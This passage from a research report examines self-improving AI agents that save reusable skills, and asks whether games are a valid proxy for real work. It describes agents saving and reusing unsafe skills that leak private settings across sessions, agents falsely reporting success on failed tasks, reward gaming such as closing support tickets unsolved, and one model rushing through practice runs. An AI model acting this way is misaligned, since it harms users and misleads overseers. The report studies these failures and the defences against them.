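In a larger test that is more relevant to auditing, the researchers built a library of 2,000 entries by adding exact duplicates and deliberately damaged variants to 229 distinct expert skills. Maintenance reduced the library to 749 entries, cutting the number of possible pairs of entries from almost 2 million to about 280,000. The system's own agent still succeeded about 80% of the time, but a human reviewer would have to read more than three times as many entries as there were original skills. The researchers acknowledge that their fixed rules can miss more complex conflicts and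 skills that do the same job but are worded differently.

### Tracking unsafe skills between sessions

A clean-up system that looks for failing skills may keep an unsafe one because it works well. *Practice Makes Unsafe*, published in August 2026, tested whether such a skill can carry harm from one session to another. In one example, a user asks a coding agent to add an automatic step that sends a project's private settings to an outside address, and to save this as the standard set-up. In a later session, the request is only to install the standard set-up, but the agent finds the saved skill and sends the settings out again.

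The experiment has 525 tasks in 25 episodes. Each episode starts with three malicious tasks, followed by three related but harmless ones, and repeats this pattern until the agent has done nine of each. The agent's library is updated after every three tasks. Three more harmless tasks then test the final library in a new session, with no further updates.

Before each task, the harness resets the environment and deletes the old files and chat history, so only the library persists. The researchers separately recorded what the agent wrote into the library, which skills it retrieved for each task, and whether it then caused harm. A language model rated how unsafe each skill was on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted ratings of 3 or more as unsafe.

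They tested four agents (Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw), all running on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7. Each agent used five methods of writing skills, and Hermes also used its built-in method, which made 21 combinations. All 21 wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session and 15 caused harm there. (A second judge counted 14.)

The separate records show problems that a harm rate alone would hide. With a method called SkillOpt, OpenClaw wrote unsafe skills that applied very broadly, but it never retrieved them in the new session and caused no harm. Those skills could have caused harm later if a new task had matched them.

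Success rates would also have been misleading. In 12 of the 15 combinations that caused harm, the agent completed more of the new session's tasks with a library than without one, so a company that tracked only completed work would have concluded that the library was a success.

Reading the skills would have helped, but perhaps not much. The model that rated the skills also rated how legitimate their unsafe steps looked. The averages were often close to 4 out of 5, where 4 means that a step looks legitimate to everyone except a reviewer focused on security. The researchers did not test whether ordinary reviewers would miss these steps. Three people checked about 100 of the skills for safety, and their judgments of which were unsafe mostly matched the model's, so people could see the problems when they looked for them.

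Even these records didn't explain every case. In one episode, OpenClaw caused harm on two of the three final tasks, although the log showed no unsafe skills among those the agent had retrieved. The model may have rated a harmful skill as safe, or the log may have omitted something the agent read.

#### How far the results apply to ordinary work

Half of the tasks the study's agents learned from, 225 in all, were deliberately harmful. The researchers also built the episodes around patterns that had already produced this failure in trial runs. When they replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. An office agent with honest users should therefore come closer to the lower figure.

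A few malicious requests may be enough to cause harm, though. In a further test with two of the combinations, average harm in the new session rose from 16.0% with no malicious tasks to 35.3% after three and 41.3% after nine. The exact rates deserve little weight. The 16.0% starting rate is puzzling because agents without a library caused almost no harm in the main experiment. One combination, Claude Code with a method called AutoSkill, also caused harm on 34.7% of final tasks in this test but only 16.0% in the main experiment, apparently with the same schedule of tasks.

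#### SafeEvolve

The researchers also built a safeguard, SafeEvolve, that checks skills when an agent writes them and again when it retrieves them. For each new or revised skill, a critic model reads the text and the skill's history, gives it a risk score between 0 and 1, and marks any unsafe passages. A second model can delete those passages or narrow a rule that is too general, but it can't add anything. The edited version replaces the original if it still loads and the critic rates it less risky. If editing fails twice, the original goes into the library anyway, with the critic's findings attached.

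When retrieving skills, SafeEvolve ranks them by how useful they have been and how risky they seem. A task that ends in harm counts against every skill the agent retrieved for it. SafeEvolve stops using a skill after two such tasks, or once its risk score reaches 0.6. The library can hold 32 active skills, and when it is full, SafeEvolve first removes those with the worst balance of usefulness and risk.

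The researchers tested SafeEvolve on OpenClaw with two skill-writing methods. The table shows averages for the new session, which had 150 tasks.

| Safeguard | Retrieved an unsafe skill | Caused harm | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |
| SecureClaw | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| Usefulness records only | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% |

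SafeEvolve cut harm by more than four fifths, but the agent also completed fewer tasks, because removing an unsafe step can remove something that later tasks need. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, recovered almost all of the lost usefulness by accepting an edit only after replaying some harmless tasks to check that the skill still works, and by withdrawing risky skills in stages.

SecureClaw is an existing security tool that checks an OpenClaw installation and tightens it according to fixed rules. With it, the agent caused harm on one more task out of 150 than with SafeEvolve, but completed 29 more. The safeguard in the last row did not check for safety and only demoted or retired skills that didn't seem useful, yet it achieved about three quarters of SafeEvolve's reduction in harm. Much of the benefit may therefore come simply from managing the library. All these results come from one agent and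 one model.

### Practical controls

#### Versions and origins

The simplest control is to keep old versions so that someone can undo a bad change. Some of the methods in *Practice Makes Unsafe* do this. AutoSkill, for example, saves a copy and raises the version number whenever it merges new experience into an existing skill. It still caused harm on 14.7% to 29.3% of the new session's tasks, depending on the agent, because old copies help only after somebody notices a problem.

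The harness can also undo changes automatically. According to Li, the Minecraft agent built by Shi and colleagues reverses a change to its library if success on recent tasks falls by more than 20%. This would catch a change that suddenly broke many programs, but not the wrong exchange rate, because the agent would still record each report as a success.

A record of each skill's origin makes a bad entry easier to trace. The best evidence is Shang and colleagues' experiment, in which deleting harmful skills helped much more when their descendants were deleted too. SafeEvolve provides some further evidence. When the researchers stopped it from linking harmful outcomes to the skills involved, harm on the harmless learning tasks rose from 4.4% to 8.2%, although harm in the new session stayed at 4.0%.

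The two fields that SKILL.md requires, the name and description, don't record which task produced a skill, which model wrote it or which other skills the model could see. A company that wants this information will need its harness to save it when the skill is written, because reconstructing it later may be impossible.

#### Tests for each skill

A test can catch a program that has stopped working, and rerunning it takes little effort. There is good evidence for testing skills before they enter a library, including Shang and colleagues' trials on separate tasks. The evidence from *SkillOps* is harder to interpret. Success fell from 79.5% to 38.0% without the step that adds missing checks, but only to 71.9% without any maintenance between tasks. Removing that step presumably also removed checks that the agent adds while planning, so the larger drop doesn't show how much keeping a test with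 each skill helps.

Tests also need to cover situations where a skill should not run. For example, a test could give the forecast program figures already in dollars and check that it returns an error. That would prevent the double conversion even if nobody thought of the other program, though someone would still have to realise that dollar figures might turn up.

#### Expiry and retirement

Hermes, one of the four agents in the misevolution study, has a maintenance routine that marks skills as stale after 30 days and archives them after 90, though users can restore them. The experiment's episodes were too short to use this routine, so they provide no evidence on whether it helps. A fixed time limit is a crude guide to whether a skill still works, because a web procedure may break the day after the agent saves it, while a sound accounting procedure may last for years.

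SafeEvolve's rule retires skills based on what happened when the agent used them. With the rule, 169 skills crossed the limit for harmful outcomes, and the agent never retrieved any of them again. Without it, 150 skills crossed the limit, and the agent retrieved 144 of them again.

But removing the rule raised the share of tasks completed from 40.7% to 60.7%, while harm rose only from 4.0% to 5.3%, which is two more tasks. One likely reason completion was lower with the rule is that it counts each harmful task against every skill the agent retrieved for it, so sound skills are retired along with bad ones. Quarantining suspect skills until someone has reviewed them would probably lose fewer sound ones.

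#### Permissions

Permissions limit what an agent can do, whatever instructions its skills contain. The survey *SoK* lists them among the controls for running skills, along with sandboxes and trust levels based on a skill's source, but doesn't measure their effect. SecureClaw's results come closest to a measurement here, and they are encouraging, although SecureClaw applies several kinds of rule at once.

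The main advantage of permissions is that nobody has to foresee every combination of skills. If an agent preparing a report cannot send email, no pair of skills can make it email the customer list. The limits have to apply to the whole task, because two skills whose permissions are harmless separately may be dangerous together. Permissions do not prevent mistakes that stay within the rules. The program with the wrong exchange rate only needs to read sales figures and write a report, and it should be allowed to do both.

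#### Human approval

There is little direct evidence on how well human approval works for skills that agents write, but the workload is easier to estimate. The agent that Shang and colleagues tested ended up with 179 skills. Reading them at ten minutes each would take about 30 hours, and a reviewer with that much to read would probably start to skim.

A company can reduce the number of skills people have to review by asking for approval only when an agent is about to use a skill for the first time. Most entries in the SEAR libraries went unused, so most skills in a similar library would never need review. The company could also require approval for every change to skills that send messages, delete records or make payments.

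The choice of reviewer matters too. A programmer could approve the program with the wrong exchange rate, while an accountant might spot the error just by reading the program's description.

Approval also covers only the version that the reviewer read. Methods such as AutoSkill keep merging new experience into old skills, so an approved procedure may be different a month later. Hermes lets users pin a skill to stop the automatic review from changing it. But the agent can't correct a pinned skill either, so a person has to update it when the work changes.

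## Whether open-ended games are a good proxy for real work

Much of the evidence on skill libraries comes from games. A company might use this evidence to choose between two models, to decide how its agent should learn from experience, or to find out what could go wrong. A game could be a good guide for one of these purposes and a poor one for the others.

Psychologists who design tests distinguish two kinds of validity that also apply to game benchmarks. A test has convergent validity if its scores agree with scores on other tests of the same ability, for example if the models that do best in Minecraft also do best on a benchmark of office tasks. It has predictive validity if its scores forecast an outcome that matters, for example if Minecraft scores predicted how many of a company's customer requests each model would handle correctly next month. Nearly all the evidence concerns convergent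 validity, because an office benchmark is itself only a stand-in for office work.

### Whether games and work rank models alike

*LMGAME-BENCH* (2025) tested 13 models on six well-known games, including *Tetris*, the courtroom game *Ace Attorney* and *Sokoban*, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. It then compared the models' scores on these games with their scores on ordinary benchmarks. Mathematics and coding benchmarks correlated most strongly with *Sokoban* and *Tetris*, and language benchmarks with *Ace Attorney*. So there may be no general skill at games, and a company would have to pick a game that resembles its work. But 13 models aren't many for separating several abilities, and some of the pattern could be chance.

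Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) used more games and fewer models in *AI GAMESTORE*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write simplified versions of 100 popular games from Apple's App Store and the online shop Steam, while people tested the results and asked for corrections. Seven models and 106 people then played the games in two-minute episodes. The best model reached only 8.5% of the median human score, but the models' scores correlated at 0.94 with a general index of AI capability.

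With seven models, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.64 to 0.99. Ying and colleagues also couldn't statistically separate the top six models, so much of the correlation may come from the gap between those six and the seventh. They selected games that a person could reasonably play within a few minutes, so the games were not open-ended and lacked the slow accumulation of tools that makes Minecraft interesting for this purpose.

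#### A common factor

Both results could come from a common factor, a general ability that raises a model's scores on almost everything. Among children, shoe size correlates with reading ability, because older children have bigger feet and more schooling. In the same way, a newer and larger model will tend to be better at both *Tetris* and tax law. Suppose a game score has a correlation of *r*₁ with general ability, a work score has a correlation of *r*₂ with it, and the two scores have nothing else in common. Their correlation with each other is then

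*r*₁ × *r*₂.

Values of 0.94 and 0.90 give 0.85, which looks like strong agreement even though the game involves no skill specific to the work.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes an index that gives each model a single capability score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a statistical framework for scoring models on one such scale even if they never took the same test. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index draws on 59 benchmarks, including a board game, a set of chess puzzles and the game collection BALROG, as well as tests of software repair. Any correlation between a game and this index therefore partly reflects how well game scores correlate with each other.

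ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) allows a more useful, direct comparison of games with work, because its 134 tasks include both. Eight are video games or simulators, and 19 reproduce professional work in finance, education, healthcare and law that would take an experienced person about three days. The rest cover science, software, optimisation and formal mathematics. Agents worked on each task for 12 hours. The table shows their average scores out of 100 in four of the six task families.

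| Model | Games | Professional work | Software | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.3 | 47.0 | 67.4 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 39.1 | 45.7 | 65.0 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.0 | 38.8 | 54.1 | 40.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 29.3 | 43.5 | 50.9 | 24.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 16.9 | 37.0 | 43.0 | 14.1 |

These figures give a correlation of 0.91 between games and professional work, compared with 0.90 for science, 0.87 for software and 0.74 for mathematics. With only five models, the differences between these correlations mean very little. Games seem to rank models for professional work about as well as any other demanding task would, which is what we would expect if a common factor affected all the scores.

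The ranking is least helpful where a company would most want it. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1 were almost level in games, yet GLM-5.1 scored nearly five points higher on professional work. A buyer choosing between two similar models would have learned nothing from the games about which to prefer. (Nobody needs a game to find out that Opus 4.8 is better than DeepSeek-V4-Pro.)

### How the strongest models do at real work

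A model can lead the rankings in both games and real work and still not be good enough to do the work. The results of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, look very different in games and at work.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra's result |
|---|---|
| *Slay the Spire*, easiest setting | Won 98% of runs |
| *Slay the Spire*, hardest setting | Won 17% of runs |
| *Slay the Spire 2*, hardest setting | Won 35% of runs |
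| ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's harness | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 62.7% |
| 11 tasks from Epoch AI's own work | Roughly tied for first, but not reliably good enough |

*Slay the Spire* is a strategy game in which the player builds a deck of cards while fighting a long series of battles. Chen (2026) notes in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* that the best models could barely beat the game a few months earlier. The win rates in the table come from *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), which puts the best human players' win rate at about 85% on the hardest setting.

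ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that once the model understood how a puzzle worked, it generally solved it about as efficiently as people do. But the programmer Simon Willison points out that the score depended heavily on the harness. OpenAI's harness, which preserved the model's reasoning between requests and condensed long histories, scored 37 points higher than the standard one at a lower cost. A company that uses a different harness can't assume it will get either result.

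OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credited the model with unmatched judgement on the most demanding professional work. However, when Epoch AI's researchers gave six models 11 realistic tasks from their own organisation, such as designing graphics, building interactive data tools and drafting short research articles, none reliably met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its staff. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee, and one attempt without help. According to Mantell and Stewart, the leading models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and fell short on designing informative experiments and interpreting results.

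Newer models have also fallen short of the employee standard. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met it, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capability index. The standard comes from one small organisation, and a new employee who handed in a weak draft would normally get comments and a second chance. Still, these tasks are closer to a job than anything in Minecraft, and winning 98% of runs at a card game did not guarantee doing them well.

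There is a similar gap in machine-learning research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of that paper's improvement, after using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test covered only one technique, and the task was unusually hard.

#### Work that benchmarks leave out

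In a February 2026 report for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham reviewed benchmarks that try to measure economic value. They expect progress on these benchmarks to accompany real usefulness, but think the tasks are too self-contained to show that AI could take over whole jobs. In a self-contained task, someone has already gathered the files, decided what the result should look like and removed everything irrelevant. An accountant does much of that work, and also chases a colleague for a missing receipt, notices a problem that nobody asked about, and answers for the figures six months later.

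*EdgeBench* also leaves out tasks whose main difficulty is visual, especially those that require operating a program through its screen. This is reasonable, because otherwise its developers couldn't tell poor learning from poor visual perception. But much office software can only be operated through the screen, and a game can test this skill when a work benchmark doesn't. Mantell and Stewart suggest that *Slay the Spire* may be informative about computer work because the agent has to click the right things on the screen for long stretches.

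### Practice at an obscure board game

Rankings compare models at one moment. For a self-improving agent, it matters more whether a way of learning that works in a game also works in a job. The first step is to establish that agents learn in the game at all, and for one board game, the answer to that question changed within months.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (1 July 2026) introduced a benchmark called EBR-bench. Agents repeatedly play the opening segment of *Earthborne Rangers*, a card game about exploring a wilderness, and can achieve up to 21 objectives each time. Epoch AI chose the game because few people have written about it, so models are unlikely to have memorised good strategies, and because it needs hardly any spatial reasoning. An experienced person takes two to four hours per playthrough. The agents had the rules, a card database and a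 folder for notes (a memory bank, in the terms used for office agents), and were told that only their last few playthroughs would count.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve across 30 playthroughs. They stayed far below an experienced human player, who achieved 20 objectives.

The records give some idea why. The player's deck of cards also serves as a health bar, and an in-game day ends when the deck runs out. Threats in the landscape remove cards, a loss called fatigue. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round to fatigue and gets about 15 rounds out of a day, while random play loses 3.5 and gets about five. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1 and got fewer than eight, largely because they rushed at objectives without dealing with the threats first. They also tried few different decks, though the strongest deck might score twice as much as the weakest. Near the end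 of its practice, Gemini ended four playthroughs as fast as it could to reach the ones that counted.

Poor notes were only part of the problem. When Epoch AI gave the agents a strategy guide by an experienced player, they achieved just 2 to 3.5 more objectives, though a later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more. Agents that gain so little from a strategy guide would also gain little from a skill library, even a good one.

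#### Changes to the test

An outside auditor, Generality Labs, objected that the benchmark might be holding the agents back. It found that their notes filled up with irrelevant anecdotes and contradictions that nobody corrected, and recommended forcing the agents to reorganise them. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* explains why the designers refused: whether an agent keeps its notes in order is part of what they want to measure. They did add a better measure of learning. If *S*₁₀ is the better of an agent's last two scores when it has ten playthroughs, and *S*₂ is its better score when it has only two playthroughs in all, the learning score is

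*L* = *S*₁₀ − *S*₂.

This separates an agent that learns from one that was good to begin with. In July, every model's learning score was negative or indistinguishable from zero.

GPT-6 Astra's results jumped in September. In a 7 October update, Epoch AI reported that the model had earned perfect scores on more than half of its attempts, all by using one overpowered card that let it bypass much of the game's difficulty. Earlier models had used the card without discovering how much it could do. The best human player had found the same trick, so this was a legitimate way to win. But Epoch AI wanted to measure learning in general rather than the discovery of a single trick, so it banned the card on 22 September. Several other leading models scored about the same without it.

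By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had achieved five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one version of the experiment, and other leading models had gained two or three. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou later named Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Ou presumably didn't count Opus 5.5 because its gain appeared in only one version.

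Comparing the models with people needs some care, because Epoch AI computes learning differently for people. A person can't forget the game and start again, so the learning score for the 13 people who completed the study is their improvement over their own first two playthroughs. They knew those playthroughs didn't count and may have taken them less seriously, which would exaggerate how much they learned and make the gap between people and models look larger than it is.

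By the end of the year, it would have been wrong to conclude from the July result that agents can't learn from their own notes. The models had changed most; the note-taking setup had stayed much the same. Reports of game experiments on memory, including those on Voyager, should therefore give the date and name the model.

### Twelve hours on one task

*EdgeBench* appeared six days after the first EBR-bench report and came to what looks like the opposite conclusion about two of the same models. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, which learned nothing from 30 games of *Earthborne Rangers*, improved steadily over 12 hours on tasks of all six kinds, including games. Averaged over the tasks, the best score so far at time *t* closely followed the curve

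*S*(*t*) = *S*ₘₐₓ / [1 + (*t*½ / *t*)^β],

where *S*ₘₐₓ is the ceiling the agent is approaching, *t*½ is the time it takes to get halfway there, and β controls how suddenly the progress comes. Opus 4.8 had 39.0 points after two hours and 51.3 after twelve.

The curve tracks the best score so far, so it can't go down, and an agent that only made lucky guesses would also produce a rising line. ByteDance's researchers checked for this on 17 tasks. Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 in one continuous 12-hour run, but only 36.1 when they split the same time into six fresh two-hour attempts and kept the best. The 6.9-point difference is good evidence that accumulated experience helped.

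The same formula fits games and professional work, which might suggest that agents learn both in the same way. The researchers even offer a mechanism. Suppose each solved part of a task makes other parts easier to reach, as a wooden pickaxe does in Minecraft. If *x* is the share of the task already solved, progress depends on both *x* and what remains:

d*x* / d(log *t*) = β*x*(1 − *x*).

Solving this equation gives the curve above, but other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points compared with 0.39 for this one. The smooth shape also appears only after averaging over many tasks, while individual tasks show plateaus, sudden jumps and reversals. A shared curve is therefore weak evidence that a learning method will transfer from games to work.

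Feedback is a likely reason the same models learned in *EdgeBench* but not in *Earthborne Rangers*. An *EdgeBench* agent can submit its work to a judge, receive a score or comments, and continue from the same files. In one task, an agent tried to reproduce the analysis of a gravitational-wave signal. It made 224 submissions, 27 of which noticeably improved its best score, and raised its score from 42.8 to 67.0. It could keep every improvement and undo every failure. In *Earthborne Rangers*, the board resets after each playthrough and the agent keeps only its notes. Few clients would read 224 drafts, so in this respect the board game may be closer to office work than *EdgeBench*'s professional tasks are.

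There is a small test of whether one method suits both. Harnesses condense an agent's history when it exceeds a limit that designers can set. On 42 *EdgeBench* tasks, increasing this limit from 200,000 tokens to about a million raised Opus 4.8's score by 4.4 to 5.8 points. On EBR-bench, the same model did 3.4 percentage points better with the smaller limit, and GPT-5.5 did 13.3 points better. A company that copied the best setting from the board game might have made its agent worse at longer projects.

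The evidence from training is somewhat more encouraging. *LMGAME-BENCH* reports that reinforcement learning on *Sokoban* and *Tetris* also improved a model's results in Blocksworld, a planning puzzle, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. But this training changed the model's weights, and a *Tetris* procedure saved in a skill library would not help an agent shop online.

### The argument for games

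In introducing EBR-bench, Epoch AI defended games as a reasonable proxy for learning on the job. Spelled out, the argument for the proxy goes roughly like this:

1. Real work takes a long time, and early decisions affect later ones. Long games are the same.
2. Researchers can repeat a game as often as they need.
3. A game measures progress exactly.
4. In an unfamiliar game, an agent has to work things out for itself, as it would in a new job.
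5. So an agent that learns well in such games will probably learn well at work.

The first premise is true of *Earthborne Rangers* and Minecraft but not of the two-minute games in *AI GAMESTORE*. Even a long game takes only hours to play through, however, whereas it may take a year to learn that a purchasing decision was wrong.

Repeating a game many times can be expensive. Epoch AI halved the number of runs in its larger experiments to pay for new ones, and dropped its 18-playthrough runs because they cost a lot and changed little. Willison reports that Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results cost $19,000 with one harness and $26,000 with the other. Still, a game is far easier to repeat than a month of work in an accounts department.

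An exact score is useful only if it measures the right thing. The banned card raised the score without the kind of learning Epoch AI was looking for, and Voyager's item count didn't measure how well the agent did familiar tasks.

The fourth premise holds for obscure games but not for famous ones. *LMGAME-BENCH* found that models scored higher on *Ace Attorney* the more closely their output resembled transcripts that fans had put online. Disguising names and rewording the text removed the link. Minecraft has the same weakness. *Slay the Spire* is nearly ten years old, so Epoch AI also tested the 2026 sequel, where Astra did reasonably well. An obscure game is a better stand-in for a company's internal systems, which are also absent from models' training data.

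Epoch AI connects these premises to its conclusion by arguing that "the core activity of figuring something out from scratch is similar" in a game and in a job. That may be right about figuring things out. But games appeal to researchers because they offer easy repetition and exact scores, which real work seldom does. Those features also make a game easier to learn in than an office.

#### Kind and wicked environments

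The psychologist Robin Hogarth's distinction between kind and wicked learning environments fits this problem well. In a kind environment, the feedback people get while learning closely matches the situation in which they will use what they learned. In a wicked one, the feedback is missing, late or misleading. One of his examples is a physician in early twentieth-century New York who was admired for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt each patient's tongue without washing his hands in between, so he was spreading the disease himself, and every correct prediction made him more confident in his method.

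Experience alone makes a mistake like that worse, because the learner can't see the cases that would reveal it. Like the physician, the customer-service agent that learned to grant unreasonable refunds because they earned good ratings couldn't see those cases. Neither can an agent that uses the wrong exchange rate in a monthly report and never receives a complaint.

Games are mostly easy to learn from, and the case against using them as a proxy for real work rests on the features that make them so. Success is visible, and an agent can start over without penalty. An EBR-bench agent, for example, can waste eight playthroughs without losing a point. The rules also stay fixed, so a lesson from the first playthrough is still true in the tenth. At work, a supplier can change its prices or the finance department can change a policy, and last year's lesson then misleads the agent.

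Each of these premises fails for some games and holds for some work. For example, EBR-bench agents have to discover which achievements count towards the 21 objectives, while programming with a good set of tests provides fairly quick and reliable feedback.

Researchers could also make games more wicked by changing a rule halfway through a campaign without telling the agent, hiding the score for ten playthroughs, or rewarding a bad habit for a while before punishing it. Epoch AI's card ban came close to such an experiment, but Epoch AI removed the card from the game and the reference material together, so its results don't show how well an agent gives up an outdated lesson. An agent's next few scores would have shown this if it had kept its old notes with advice to use the banned card.

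### Which risks show up in games

The remaining differences are that a game usually puts no one else's interests at stake and has no permissions for an agent to exceed. These matter less for how well agents learn than for what harm they might do.

Games can reveal bad habits that could arise wherever an agent is scored. When GPT-6 Astra used the overpowered card, it found an easier route to a high score than the designers intended, which was harmless in a game. The same ability could lead an office agent scored on closed support tickets to close difficult ones without solving them. Generality Labs also saw agents leave contradictions in their notes about a board game, and there is no obvious reason the same models would keep tidier notes about invoices.

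Other risks arise when people have to rely on an agent's own report of its work, which games don't require. Owen and Bye subtitled their article "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", a warning about agents that overstate what they have achieved. An agent can also falsely claim success in *Earthborne Rangers*, but the game engine counts the objectives, so nobody has to rely on the claim. In customer service, agents reported success in almost half of the airline and retail tasks they had failed, and the customer may see only the false claim.

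Minecraft, as Voyager played it, can't be used to test whether an agent would leak a company's private settings, because the game contains no private settings and no outsider to send them to. Voyager's stored skills could be unreliable but hardly unsafe, so a perfect safety record would show only that there was nobody to hurt. If a risk appears in a game, that is a reason to look for it in real work, but its absence is reassuring only if the game gave the agent an opportunity to do the harm.

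Multiplayer games add other players with interests of their own, but many allow behaviour that would be wrong in an office. Bluffing is part of poker, so an agent that deceives an opponent may be dishonest or may simply be playing the game, and researchers can't tell which from its play. A simulated company is a better test, because researchers can give the agent a customer it could mislead and a record it could open without permission, with a rule against doing either.
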